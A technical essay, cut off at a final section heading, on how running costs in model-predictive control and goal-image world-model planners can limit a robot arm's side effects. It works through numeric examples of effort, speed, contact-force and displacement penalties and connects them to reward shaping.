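# Running costs in model-predictive control as a limit on a robot's side effects

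## Model-predictive control, running costs and terminal costs

In model-predictive control (MPC), a computer uses a model to plan a short way ahead, the machine executes the first action or actions of the plan, and the computer plans again from the new state. Process engineers used MPC in chemical plants long before roboticists used it for arms. Suppose a robot arm has to move a mug to the spot on a table shown in a photograph, and a drinking glass stands in between. Many sequences of movements would get the mug there. Some carry it over the glass, some go around, and some go straight through and knock the glass over or onto the floor. The planner ranks these sequences by a number, called the cost, and chooses the one with the lowest cost it finds. What happens to the glass therefore depends heavily on whether the designers based the cost on where a plan ends, what happens on the way, or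 both.

### The planning loop

Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, traces the idea to a paper by Propoĭ of 1963. Others reinvented it several times during the 1960s, but computers were too slow for it to have much impact. It first succeeded in the 1970s in chemical process control, where the plants change slowly and where linear models with quadratic costs kept the calculation short enough to finish in time. Faster hardware and better algorithms have since brought it to much quicker machines, but the loop is the same. For the arm with the mug it runs like this:

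1. Observe. Cameras and joint sensors report the current state of the arm and the table.
2. Propose. The planner generates candidate action sequences, each covering a fixed number of future steps. That number is the horizon.
3. Predict. A model computes what would follow from each candidate. The model may consist of equations of motion that an engineer wrote down, or it may be a world model, meaning a learned model that predicts what follows from the robot's actions.
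4. Score. The planner reduces each predicted future to one number, its cost.
5. Act. The arm executes the first action (sometimes the first few) of the cheapest sequence.
6. Repeat, starting from a fresh observation.

Replanning lets the method work even with a mediocre model. If the mug slips a little in the gripper, the robot observes the slip and allows for it in the next plan. But if a glass has already fallen, replanning doesn't undo that, and the new plan starts from a table with a fallen glass on it.

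Because the robot replans before finishing each plan, it rarely reaches a plan's last state. With a horizon of 20 steps and one action per plan, the arm carries out the first of 20 planned actions, then discards the rest or uses them as a first guess for the next plan. "Terminal" here means the end of the plan, which may come well before the end of the task.

### The general objective

Most MPC planners score a candidate with some version of this formula:

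J = φ(x_N) + Σ L(x_t, u_t), where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, …, N − 1

Here x_t is the state at step t, u_t is the action at that step, and N is the horizon. The robot has just observed x_0, and x_N is the last predicted state. The model f predicts each state from the previous state and action, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). The function φ is the terminal cost, which depends only on x_N. The function L is the running cost, which is summed over the steps of the plan. J is the total cost, and the planner looks for actions u_0, …, u_{N−1} that make it small. Grüne writes the same objective in different notation and treats "stage cost" and "running cost" as synonyms. Tedrake (2024), in his MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics*, gives a continuous-time version with an integral instead of the sum.

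A typical running cost penalizes abrupt commands. *Optimization of the Model Predictive Control Meta-Parameters Through Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, has a running cost made up of a task-specific term and a weighted square of the change in the control input since the previous step. Take a single motor and a weight of 0.1. If the command jumps from 2 to 5 in one step, the charge is 0.1 × 3² = 0.9. If it climbs to 5 in three steps of 1, the charge is 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.3. The command ends at the same value for a third of the price. (Strictly, this term depends on the previous action as well as the current one, so to fit the formula above the designer counts the previous action as part of the state.)

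The terminal cost can serve two purposes. In classical control, it accounts for what happens beyond the planning horizon. Ideally, according to the survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it captures the cost-to-go, which is all the cost the system would still incur after the plan ends. A good estimate lets the planner use a short horizon. In practice, engineers often choose the function by rule of thumb or to guarantee stability. *Optimization of the Model Predictive Control Meta-Parameters Through Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes learning it from experience. This kind of terminal cost includes future running costs, along with any penalty for rough handling that the designers put in them. A planner that works from a photograph usually has the other kind, which only measures how far the predicted end of the plan is from the goal.

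### Scoring a plan against a picture

A goal image is a picture of the desired final scene, used as the objective. In research tests, it is often a frame from a recording. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) uses a frame from a held-out demonstration, a fixed number of steps after the starting point, which guarantees that some sequence of actions can reach it. In deployment, according to the paper, the picture would come from a single human demonstration or a system that generates sub-goals.

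Comparing raw pixels would be a poor way to tell whether two scenes match, so these planners first pass each picture through an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its latent representation, or encoding). The lists are long. In the system that Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, describe, the encoder cuts the image into 256 patches and assigns 1,280 numbers to each, about 328,000 in all. The world model then predicts future encodings directly and never has to draw a future picture. The usual objective is

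J = ‖ẑ_N − z_g‖²

where z_g is the encoding of the goal image, ẑ_N is the encoding that the world model predicts for the end of the plan (the hat marks a prediction), and the bars with the exponent mean: subtract the two lists number by number, square the differences and add them up. Some implementations take the average instead of the sum, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. This is the latent distance. In terms of the general formula, φ is the latent distance and L is zero. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, plan this way and leave regularizing terms in the planning objective to future work; later planners have often kept the terminal cost as the only cost.

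The method allows a running cost. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) adds one to a goal-image planner. At every predicted step, the planner incurs a weighted penalty based on how badly a second network reconstructs the predicted encoding. Bad reconstruction suggests that the plan has reached situations unlike the training data. The penalty therefore guards against the world model's mistakes, and it would stop the robot from breaking a glass only by luck.

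### How the planner searches

There are too many possible action sequences to score them all, so goal-image planners mostly search with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which was invented in the 1990s to estimate the probabilities of rare events. Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, scores each one, and keeps the few lowest-cost sequences, called the "elites". It then adjusts the centre and spread of the distribution to match the elites and draws a new batch. After several rounds, the samples cluster around a low-cost plan, which may be the best overall or only the best among similar plans. At the next time step, the planner usually starts from the old centre, shifted forward by one action.

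The number of action sequences a planner tests varies a good deal. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use batches of 50 sequences and 30 rounds for each decision, so the world model has to simulate 1,500 futures, each 5 to 25 steps long depending on the task, before the robot moves.

CEM needs only the value of the cost, not its derivatives, so a designer can add any term that a program can compute from a predicted future, even an abrupt one such as a fixed penalty if the glass falls over. However, CEM can only choose among the sequences it samples. If none of them carries the mug clear of the glass, even a well-designed cost cannot make CEM choose one that does.

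CEM also has no standard of its own for judging candidates. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that in the usual goal-image planner, latent distance alone decides how they rank. There is good evidence that this distance can misjudge progress on the task itself, let alone effects on bystanders. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated agent that had to reach distant points in two rooms joined by a doorway. With latent distance as the terminal cost, it succeeded in 7.0% of episodes. With a learned cost that estimates how many steps separate two states, and the same world model and search, it succeeded in 96.7%. The encoding did contain the agent's position, but position made up less than 1% of the latent distance, so other differences between the images outweighed it. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found the same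 weakness in a similar two-room task, where a spot just across the wall from the goal looks close but is far away by the legal route. A corrected cost raised success from 54% to 98%. Both are navigation tasks in simulation, and Li, Wang and colleagues got less clear-cut gains on a task that involves pushing an object. Still, these results show that even the controlled agent's position can count for very little in the latent distance, so it would be unwise to assume that the position of a glass in the background counts for much.

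### Penalties and limits

A designer who wants the arm to handle the glass gently can give the planner either a weighted penalty or a hard limit. A weighted penalty adds a term to J, and the weight sets how much that term counts relative to progress toward the goal. A hard limit is a bound that the plan may not cross, even if crossing it would lower J.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Plan A ends with a goal cost of 2 but presses on the glass with 30 newtons at one step. Plan B presses with only 5 newtons, but it takes a longer way round and ends further from the goal, with a goal cost of 5. At a weight of 0.1 per newton, A costs 2 + 3 = 5 and B costs 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, so the planner picks A. At a weight of 0.2, A costs 8 and B costs 6, so the planner picks B. A hard limit of 20 newtons rules out A whatever the weight, even if its goal cost were zero. However, a large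 weight can act much like a hard limit, and certain "exact" penalties match one precisely once the weight is high enough. Pinneri and colleagues used a heavy penalty in this way to stop a simulated running animal from rolling, which strong optimizers tend to discover as a way to travel. They applied the penalty to large body angles.

Limits on actions are easy to enforce in CEM. Pinneri and colleagues clip each sampled action to the permitted range. Limits on the results of actions are harder to enforce and, unlike penalties, can leave the planner with no admissible plan. Suppose the arm already presses on the glass with 25 newtons, because the model's distance estimate was wrong, and cannot back off within one step. Every available action sequence then breaks the 20-newton limit. Control theorists therefore ask for recursive feasibility, which in Grüne's account means, roughly, that if an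 admissible plan exists now, one will still exist after the robot executes the first action. His proofs assume an accurate model. If the model is inaccurate, a hard limit constrains the predicted force, and the real force may differ.

### The robot's motion and the things around it

A restriction, whether a penalty or a limit, can apply to the robot itself or to the objects around it. A generic penalty is a running cost on the robot's own motion or forces that does not refer to particular objects, such as a penalty on effort, speed, contact force or jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). It needs only quantities that the robot can measure or predict about itself, so it works in a room the designers have never seen. An object-level cost applies to what happens to things in the scene, such as being moved or toppled. To penalize toppling a glass, the planner needs a model that represents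 the glass and predicts whether it stays upright.

Designers hope to reduce disturbances, which are changes to the surroundings that the task did not require. The mug's new position is not a disturbance, since the task called for it, but the glass sliding two centimetres would be, though very likely nobody would care. Damage is a disturbance that someone minds or that cannot be easily undone, such as a broken glass or wine on a carpet. The distinction matters for reading experiments because a sensor can record that an object moved, but whether the movement was damage depends on the object and its owner.

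### Why engineers charge for the route

Control engineers first used running costs mainly to benefit the machine and the process. A controller that minimizes only the time to the goal will often switch its motors between full power in one direction and full power in the other, which wastes energy, wears out actuators and makes the motion jerky. Penalizing squared effort at every step favors moderate commands over extreme ones, and penalizing changes in command smooths them. Pinneri and colleagues tested their planner on a task in which a simulated hand opens a door, and the task includes a similar penalty on squared velocities.

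Stability gave theorists another reason. Grüne's proof assumes a running cost that is zero at the target and grows with distance from it, together with a terminal cost that, near the target, can fall at each step by at least the running cost of that step. Let V(x) be the lowest total cost J that the planner can achieve from state x. Under those assumptions every executed step lowers V by at least the running cost of that step:

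V(next state) ≤ V(current state) − L(current state, action)

Since V cannot fall below zero, the running costs must shrink towards zero, which happens only if the system approaches the target. This proof does not guarantee that a goal-image planner with L = 0 will approach the target.

Engineers tended to handle collisions separately. Tedrake lists collision avoidance among the constraints, as a requirement that the distance between the robot's geometry and the obstacles stay positive. This protects a glass if the planner knows where the glass is and treats it as an obstacle. The running costs on effort, speed and jerk have no term for the glass. An arm that moves slowly and smoothly will often hit things less hard, and an arm that avoids large forces will often stop pushing when it meets resistance, but these are mostly by-products of costs that engineers chose for the robot's sake. Finding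 out how much disturbance such costs prevent in practice, and which kinds they miss, takes experiments as well as theory.

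## What a running cost can detect that a terminal cost cannot

A running cost can assign different values to two plans that reach the same final state by different routes, while a terminal cost must assign them the same value. Whether a running cost does so depends on its formula, and some penalties that seem sensitive to the route depend only on where it starts and ends.

### Two paths to the same scene

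Suppose the arm can carry its mug to the target spot along two paths (the numbers are invented). Path A is 0.5 m long, and on the way the arm presses against a cup with a force of 3 newtons for 1 second, but friction keeps the cup from moving. Path B is 0.7 m long and touches nothing. Both paths end with the mug, the cup and the arm in the same positions.

A terminal cost gives the two paths the same score. The planner's choice then depends on accidents, such as which action sequences it happened to sample or small errors in the model's predictions. In practice, the planner may well favour path A because its horizon is limited. If the arm moves at a fixed speed and the horizon covers 0.5 m of travel, path A reaches the target within the plan while path B still has 0.2 m to go. A terminal cost that grows with the remaining distance is therefore higher for path B, so the planner can end up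 choosing the shortcut past the cup even though its cost function has no term for path length.

A running cost on path length gives the shortcut a lower cost, 0.5 against 0.7. Such a cost saves time and stops the arm from wandering, but here it makes contact more likely. In *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021) raise the same worry about success weighted by path length, a popular score for navigation robots. The score may encourage collisions because it rewards shortcuts.

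Now add a cost on contact force with weight w:

J_A = 0.5 + 3w

J_B = 0.7

The 3 is force multiplied by time, in newton-seconds (N·s). Path B has the lower cost when 3w exceeds 0.2, or when w exceeds about 0.067 m per N·s. At a weight of 0.05, path A has a cost of 0.65 and the planner chooses it. At 0.1, path A's cost rises to 0.8 and the planner chooses path B. At the threshold, the planner accepts about 6.7 cm of extra travel to avoid each newton-second of pressing. If the only clear route were 1.1 m long, the threshold would rise to 0.2 m per N·s, so a weight that protects the cup on one table may not protect it on another.

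A planner that works in steps should multiply the force at each step by the length of the step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the arm presses for ten steps and the sum is 10 × 3 × 0.1 = 3, as before. If the designer leaves out the step length, the sum is 30 and the threshold drops to about 0.0067. The threshold would then change whenever someone changed the time step.

### Turning a running cost into a terminal cost

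Control theorists regard running and terminal costs as interchangeable, which seems to contradict the example. Liberzon, in his textbook on the calculus of variations and optimal control, gives the traditional names. A problem in Bolza form has both kinds of cost, one in Lagrange form has only a running cost, and one in Mayer form has only a terminal cost. To get from Bolza form to Mayer form, one adds a variable to the state that keeps a total of the running cost so far. In step-by-step notation:

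y_0 = 0

y_{t+1} = y_t + L(x_t, u_t)

By the end of the plan, y_N equals the whole sum of running costs, and the objective becomes

J = φ(x_N) + y_N

This depends only on the last state, provided that "state" now means x and y together. In the example, L is the contact force multiplied by the step length, and y accumulates L along the path, so y is 3 at the end of path A and 0 at the end of path B. The two paths now end in different states, so a terminal cost can distinguish between them.

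Liberzon notes that the meter's starting value makes no difference because it adds the same constant to every candidate. An MPC planner can therefore reset y to zero each time it replans. But if the designer sets a hard limit on the total, such as 5 N·s of pressing over the whole task, the meter has to keep its reading from one plan to the next. Otherwise, the robot could use up the full allowance repeatedly.

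Mathematicians mostly make this conversion for convenience. The Lund University lecture notes *Lecture 5. Proof of the maximum principle* use it to shorten the proof of a central theorem of optimal control. They prove the theorem for terminal costs alone, then use the added variable to extend it to the general case. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bolza problem* likewise treats the choice of form as a matter of what suits the case.

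With a goal image the choice has consequences. The target encoding z_g comes from a photograph of a mug, a cup and a table, which would contain y only if a gauge in the scene displayed it. The predicted encoding ẑ_N probably lacks it too, since nothing in training on camera images makes a world model keep a total of contact force. A designer could append y to the encoding, set its target to zero and minimize

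J = ‖ẑ_N − z_g‖² + w·y_N

The conversion would work, but the designer would still have to choose L and supply a model that predicts it, which is all the work of adding a running cost. The conversion adds information about the route to the final state variables, and someone has to compute that information first.

### What a photograph of the result can show

Side effects fall roughly into three groups, depending on whether they last and whether they are visible. A goal image of the whole scene may already penalize lasting, visible ones, such as a toppled glass or a cup 10 cm out of place, though small objects may count for little in the latent distance. However, the comparison is with the photograph, not with the scene as the robot found it, so if someone moved the glass after taking the picture, the planner can lower its cost by shoving the glass back towards its old spot. Transient side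 effects, such as the pressing on path A or a vase that wobbles and settles, are over before the plan ends, so the final picture shows no sign of them. Many of these are harmless. Other side effects last but are hidden, such as a hairline crack in the cup, a strained hinge, or a spoon knocked behind the cooker. A running cost on force can register the pressing and the blow that cracked the cup, but not the crack itself.

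### Penalties that cancel along the way

Charging at every step does not by itself make a penalty sensitive to the route. Suppose a designer wants the robot to leave things where they are. Let d_t be the total displacement at step t, meaning the straight-line distance of each object from its original position, added up over all the objects. The designer charges the change in this total at every step, d_t − d_{t−1}. The charge is positive when objects move away from their original places and negative when they move back. Over a whole plan the charges add up to

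Σ (d_t − d_{t−1}) = (d_1 − d_0) + (d_2 − d_1) + … + (d_N − d_{N−1}) = d_N − d_0

where the sum runs over t = 1, …, N. Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. At the start of the task d_0 is zero, which leaves d_N, the final displacement. The penalty is a terminal cost written out step by step, and the one that Ni and colleagues give their simulated household robots has this form, apart from discounting.

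Take a single cup that slides 0.1 m, then another 0.1 m, and then returns in two steps of 0.1 m. The changes in displacement are +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, so the robot pays nothing. A charge on distance travelled adds up the length of every movement in whatever direction, and comes to 0.4 m. It has a drawback of its own, which shows up when the robot could also leave the cup where it pushed it:

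| What happens to the cup | Change in displacement, summed | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 |
| Slides 0.2 m and stays there | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Slides 0.2 m and comes back | 0 | 0.4 m |

With only the distance charge, putting the cup back has twice the cost of leaving it out of place. Someone who wants few movements and a tidy result needs both charges. With a weight a on final displacement and b on distance travelled, leaving the cup costs 0.2a + 0.2b and returning it costs 0.4b. Returning it therefore has the lower cost only if a is larger than b, ignoring any cost for the extra arm movement.

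When the robot replans halfway through a task, the first term in the sum is the displacement at that moment. This term is the same for every candidate, so the ranking still depends only on where the objects would be at the end of the plan. If the cup is already 0.2 m out of place, a plan that restores it scores −0.2, which is what the designer wants. This works only if the software stores the original positions. If it measures displacement from each new observation instead, the cup's new position becomes the reference, and a plan that puts it back is penalized 0.2.

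The same rewriting works for any terminal cost:

φ(x_N) = φ(x_0) + Σ [φ(x_{t+1}) − φ(x_t)], where the sum runs over t = 0, …, N − 1

Liberzon gives the continuous version, in which the running cost is the rate at which φ changes along the path. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics uses a cruder method, dividing the terminal cost evenly over the duration, so that a final cost of 10 on a five-second path becomes 2 per second. Neither method gives the planner new information about the route. If a designer makes the change in latent distance the running cost of a goal-image planner, the ranking of plans stays the same, because the changes sum to the old terminal cost minus a constant. Using the latent distance itself at every step does change the ranking, by favouring plans that get close to the goal early, but it still gives no direct weight to pressing on the cup.

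### The connection with reward shaping

The same cancellation matters in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximize a total reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. Learning can be slow when the reward comes only at the end, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Early attempts sometimes went wrong. As Grześ (2017) explains in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, if a program earned a reward in some area and leaving brought no loss to cancel it, the program could increase its total reward by revisiting that area many times.

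Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and the potential Φ is any function of the state. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. They proved that adding F doesn't change the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions. They also showed that any other addition of this general kind may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the task.

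If Φ = −d and γ = 1, F becomes d_{t−1} − d_t, which is the displacement penalty with its sign reversed. Its values cancel over a loop. This helps learning systems because, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, no policy can raise its shaped return by looping. Without discounting, a loop cannot lower the return either. Moving a cup and putting it back is a loop in the cup's position, so the same cancellation leaves the movement unpenalized.

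Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare shaping to a conservative force, where the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the path. Gravity is one such force, so lifting a cup off a shelf and setting it back takes no net work against it. Dragging the cup across a table and back loses energy to friction in both directions, and a penalty on distance travelled behaves like friction.

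The theorem might seem to imply that a displacement penalty never influences what the robot does. Grześ shows why it can. Over a finite run of N steps, shaping changes the total reward by

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The starting state is given, so Φ(s_0) cannot affect the choice of actions. The last state depends on the actions, so its potential can change which policy is best. In an example from Grześ, a program can finish in one of two states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering them yields 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1) the best policy is to finish in the state that gives no reward. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops.

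Setting the final potential to zero would defeat the purpose of a displacement penalty, because the designer wants to penalize the final displacement and the penalty would no longer affect any choice. An MPC plan always stops after N steps, so the penalty acts as a terminal cost unless the last term is set to zero. In an endless task with discounting, however, the last term shrinks towards zero, so a displacement penalty in the exact shaping form would not change the best policy.

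Discounting can also prevent these costs from cancelling. Suppose the designer adds a cost of d_t − d_{t−1} at each step and multiplies it by γ^t, without the extra γ that the shaping formula applies to the new state. With γ = 0.99, pushing a cup 0.2 m out of place at step 10 adds 0.2 × 0.904, or about 0.181, to the total cost. Putting it back at step 30 subtracts 0.2 × 0.740, or about 0.148. The net cost is about 0.033, and it would be higher the longer the cup stayed out of place. This penalizes a temporary disturbance, but only slightly, and the size of the penalty depends on a discount factor that designers usually choose for other reasons.

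Jenner and colleagues define a type of reward that gives the same total to any two finite paths with the same start, end and length. Their definition suggests a quick check on any proposed running cost, which is to compare its totals for two plans of the same length. In one, the robot moves the cup, puts it back and returns its arm to where it began. In the other, the robot stands still. If the totals are equal, the cost cannot discourage the robot from moving the cup and putting it back. The undiscounted change in displacement gives equal totals, whereas distance travelled and contact force do not. A penalty on the arm's effort also gives different totals, but it would penalize the same swing through empty air.

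## Penalizing effort, speed, acceleration and jerk

Generic penalties can protect the glass only through the way the arm's motion physically affects the things it touches or carries. Effort limits how hard a stationary arm can press. Speed largely determines how hard a moving arm strikes, while acceleration and jerk mostly affect whatever the arm is carrying.

### Effort

Effort usually means motor torque, and the penalty over a plan is

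Σ ‖u_t‖² Δt

where u_t is the list of torques at step t and Δt is the length of a step. An arm at rest against an object presses only as hard as its motors push. If the contact is 0.5 m from the axis of a single joint, a torque of 5 N·m presses with 10 newtons and a torque of 10 N·m with 20. Because the penalty squares the torque, one second of the harder push costs 100 against 25. With a high enough weight, a planner will leave a stuck cupboard door alone when it would otherwise have forced it.

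Gravity weakens this connection. An arm needs torque to hold itself up, and if the penalty counts that torque, resting the forearm on the table or on an object standing there lowers the cost. Designers can avoid this by having a separate controller compensate for the arm's weight and penalizing only the additional torque.

Momentum is a bigger problem, because a moving arm needs very little torque to keep moving. Suppose the hand is moving towards the glass at 0.5 m/s and has an effective mass of 2 kg (the mass someone would feel if they pushed the hand in that direction). Stopping it within 0.1 seconds takes a steady force of 10 newtons. If the penalty is the squared force at the hand, integrated over time, braking adds 10² × 0.1 = 10 to the running cost, while coasting into the glass adds nothing. If effort is the only thing penalized, the planner should choose the collision.

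### Path-integral control

Some sampling planners have an effort penalty built into the way they average their samples. The theory behind them, path-integral control, assumes that random noise disturbs the robot through the same motors that carry out its commands. The planner simulates many noisy futures and gives each a cost S, made up of the terminal cost and any running costs on the state. It then averages the random commands that produced those futures, using the weights

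w_i = exp(−S_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(−S_j/λ)

The temperature λ sets how strongly the weights favour low-cost futures. With λ = 1, three futures with costs of 1, 2 and 4 get weights of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Every future gets some weight, whereas the cross-entropy method would keep only the best few.

The effort penalty comes in through the noise. Without commands, the robot follows its uncontrolled motion, which is whatever gravity, momentum and noise produce. A command u shifts the centre of the noise from 0 to u. For noise with standard deviation σ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted and unshifted noise is u²/(2σ²). (This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.) In the idealized version of the problem, the weighted average gives the commands that minimize

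E[S] + λ Σ ‖u_t‖²/(2σ²)

where E[S] is the expected cost of the future. The control cost is therefore λ times the departure from the uncontrolled motion. With λ = 1 and σ = 1 N·m, a command of 1 N·m costs 0.5 per step and a command of 2 N·m costs 2. If a designer doubles σ to explore more widely and leaves λ alone, every command becomes four times cheaper.

This divergence doesn't measure side effects, because its formula contains only commands. It does compare what the robot does with what would have happened if it had done nothing, and the simulated state can include the glass. But the divergence between the two sets of futures is a sum over steps, and each term compares what comes next given the current state. A command adds to the sum because it changes how the arm moves next. A glass responds to a given knock in the same way whether or not a command caused the knock, so its response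 adds nothing. A command of 1 N·m for one step adds 0.5 to the running cost whether the hand swings through empty air or tips the glass off a shelf.

If noise alone would cause an event with probability p, making the event certain incurs an effort penalty of at least λ ln(1/p). For a glass so close to the arm that random jitter would topple it one time in 100, the minimum is about 4.6λ. It is the same for moving a napkin that jitter would shift one time in 100, because the formula takes no account of how much anyone minds. The same bound applies to the robot's task. If jitter would carry the mug to its target one time in a million, moving it there on purpose incurs a penalty of at least 13.8λ. An effort penalty light enough to let the robot do its task is therefore probably light enough to let it topple the glass.

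Planners of this general type need something else to keep the arm from hitting its surroundings. In *Fast Joint Space Model-Predictive Control for Reactive Manipulation* (2021), Bhardwaj, Sundaralingam and colleagues sample motions in joint-angle space and use a separate learned check on raw sensor data to avoid collisions.

### Speed

A speed penalty usually has the form Σ ‖v_t‖² Δt, where v_t is the velocity of the hand or of the joints. Its value for the surroundings comes mainly from softer impacts. Suppose an arm of effective mass m hits a fixed object at speed v, and the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k. The arm stops when the spring has absorbed its kinetic energy:

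½mv² = ½kx²

Here x is the compression of the spring, which comes to v√(m/k). The force in a spring is kx, so the peak force is

F = v√(km)

With an effective mass of 2 kg and a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, an impact at 0.5 m/s produces about 71 newtons, and an impact at 0.1 m/s produces about 14. The international safety standard for robots that work next to people uses this kind of relation to turn force limits into speed limits.

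Low speed also reduces how far the robot moves before the replanning loop can respond to a contact. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react to a touch, a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels another 5 cm, while one moving at 0.1 m/s travels only 1 cm. Padding can also soften an impact, without any change to the plan. If it cuts the stiffness to a quarter, the peak force halves.

The formula assumes that the object does not move. For a free-standing 0.3 kg glass, the reduced mass, 2 × 0.3/(2 + 0.3) ≈ 0.26 kg, replaces m, and the peak force at 0.5 m/s drops to about 26 newtons. But the glass moves off at 0.43 m/s if it stays against the hand, or at up to 0.87 m/s if it bounces away (ignoring friction with the table), so the lower force comes with a larger disturbance. At 0.1 m/s the impact is much weaker, but an arm that keeps moving will still push the glass off the table. A speed penalty delays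 the fall and gives someone longer to notice, but it does not penalize the fall itself.

### A velocity limit for unexpected impacts

In clutter, a robot often can't see what it is about to hit. *Fast reaching in clutter while regulating forces using model predictive control* (Killpack and Kemp, 2013) presents a controller for this situation, designed for an arm with tactile sensors along its whole length. The controller penalizes measured contact forces above a threshold and limits joint velocities to soften impacts it can't predict.

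The limit comes from the momentum of a collision. In the worst case the arm bounces back at full speed, which reverses the joint velocities q̇ and changes the momentum by 2M(q)q̇. The mass matrix M(q) describes how hard the joints are to speed up or slow down when the arm is in posture q. A contact force F at a distance d from a joint, lasting for a time τ, can change that joint's momentum by dFτ. The controller therefore requires

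|2M(q)q̇| ≤ dFτ

at every predicted step, with F set to the force threshold.

This speed limit varies with posture, whereas a uniform limit would have to be low enough for the arm's worst posture. For a single joint with a 2 kg mass at the end of a weightless link, the resistance to turning is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 kg·m² at a reach of 0.5 m and 0.125 kg·m² at 0.25 m. The folded arm may therefore turn four times as fast as the extended one, so its hand may travel twice as fast. Only the product of the constants d and τ matters, and they don't describe an actual collision. The researchers tuned the product on a real robot until the measured impact forces came close to the threshold.

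In the original simulations, the arm reached its goals up to twice as fast as with an earlier controller, while forces stayed near the threshold. The earlier controller planned one step ahead and ignored the arm's momentum. The researchers later simulated 1,200 reaches per controller in each of four conditions, in which a three-joint arm had to work its way between rigid cylinders:

| Cylinders | Force threshold | Highest force, earlier controller | Highest force, velocity-limited | Mean time, earlier controller | Mean time, velocity-limited |
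|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 N | 68.2 N | 21.0 N | 22.3 s | 12.8 s |
| 20 | 25 N | 74.6 N | 38.2 N | 22.3 s | 10.9 s |
| 80 | 5 N | 122.1 N | 22.6 N | 21.1 s | 14.6 s |
| 80 | 25 N | 196.4 N | 39.5 N | 21.1 s | 14.2 s |

The times cover only the reaches that both controllers completed. With 80 cylinders, each controller reached less than a third of its targets.

The faster controller had the lower peak forces in every condition, so a robot doesn't have to be slow everywhere to avoid its hardest impacts. It is unclear how much of this is due to the velocity limit, because the newer controller also had a longer horizon and a model of the arm's momentum, and the researchers tuned it with an automated search while the earlier one kept its existing settings. The cylinders were fixed in place, so the simulations measured forces but could not show whether the arm would topple an object. When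 the researchers tried movable objects, the controller moved the arm too slowly and cautiously, probably because its model treated every contact as stiff.

On the real robot, noise in the velocity readings sometimes left the planner with no admissible plan, so the researchers replaced the limit with a penalty. The arm then completed 90 of 105 reaches into artificial foliage. With a threshold of 5 newtons, the arm's tactile sleeve recorded forces of up to 13.9 newtons.

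### Slowing down only near contact

A generic speed penalty applies across the whole room. Crossing one metre takes 2 seconds at 0.5 m/s and 10 seconds at 0.1 m/s, and most of the extra time goes on stretches where there is nothing to hit. If the planner knows where the obstacles are, it can slow down only where that helps. *Collision Avoidance in Model Predictive Control using Velocity Damper* describes an MPC constraint that takes account of both the distance to an obstacle and the relative velocity. A typical velocity damper requires

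approach speed ≤ v_max (d − d_stop)/(d_slow − d_stop)

where d is the current distance, d_slow is the distance at which braking begins and d_stop is the minimum separation. With v_max = 0.5 m/s, d_slow = 0.30 m and d_stop = 0.05 m, the arm may approach at 0.25 m/s from 17.5 cm away and at 0.1 m/s from 10 cm away. It may also pass at full speed alongside the obstacle, as long as it isn't getting closer. This is no longer a generic penalty, because it needs the position of the glass.

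Sometimes the designer knows which contact will happen, even without a map of the room. A walking robot, for example, has to put its feet on the floor. In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) worked with aibo, Sony's robot dog, whose owners had complained about its loud footsteps. Part of a foot's kinetic energy turns into sound when it lands, so a slower landing should be quieter. The researchers therefore penalized the squared velocity of the feet at contact and measured the effect with a microphone. They trained the walking controller in simulation by reinforcement learning, with smaller penalties on the acceleration of the joints and the angular acceleration of the body.

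In simulation, the average contact velocity fell from 0.417 m/s with an ordinary learned controller to 0.123 m/s with the quiet one. A foot landing at the lower speed has about one-eleventh the kinetic energy. On the real robot, the quiet controller made less noise than the ordinary one at each walking speed the researchers compared. It was also quieter than both of Sony's commercial controllers, including one designed for quiet walking. The feet moved quickly through the air and slowed just before landing, so the robot could keep to its commanded speed.

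This is good evidence that a motion penalty can reduce an effect outside the robot, though the penalties don't account for all of the reduction. The quiet controller could also vary the stiffness of the robot's joints during each step, and it used switches in the robot's feet to detect contact. A version with fixed joint stiffness still reduced the noise, but by less. Without the foot switches, the robot did not walk.

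The quiet controller was also the worst of those tested at climbing slopes, while the loudest climbed the steepest, at 7 degrees. The researchers began training with a weight of 5 on foot velocity and raised it to 25 once the robot could walk. When they kept it at 5, and kept the other noise penalties at their lower weights, they got about half of the noise reduction. When they used the heavier penalties from the start, the robot never learned to walk, since it could stay quiet by standing still.

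### Acceleration and jerk on a simple reach

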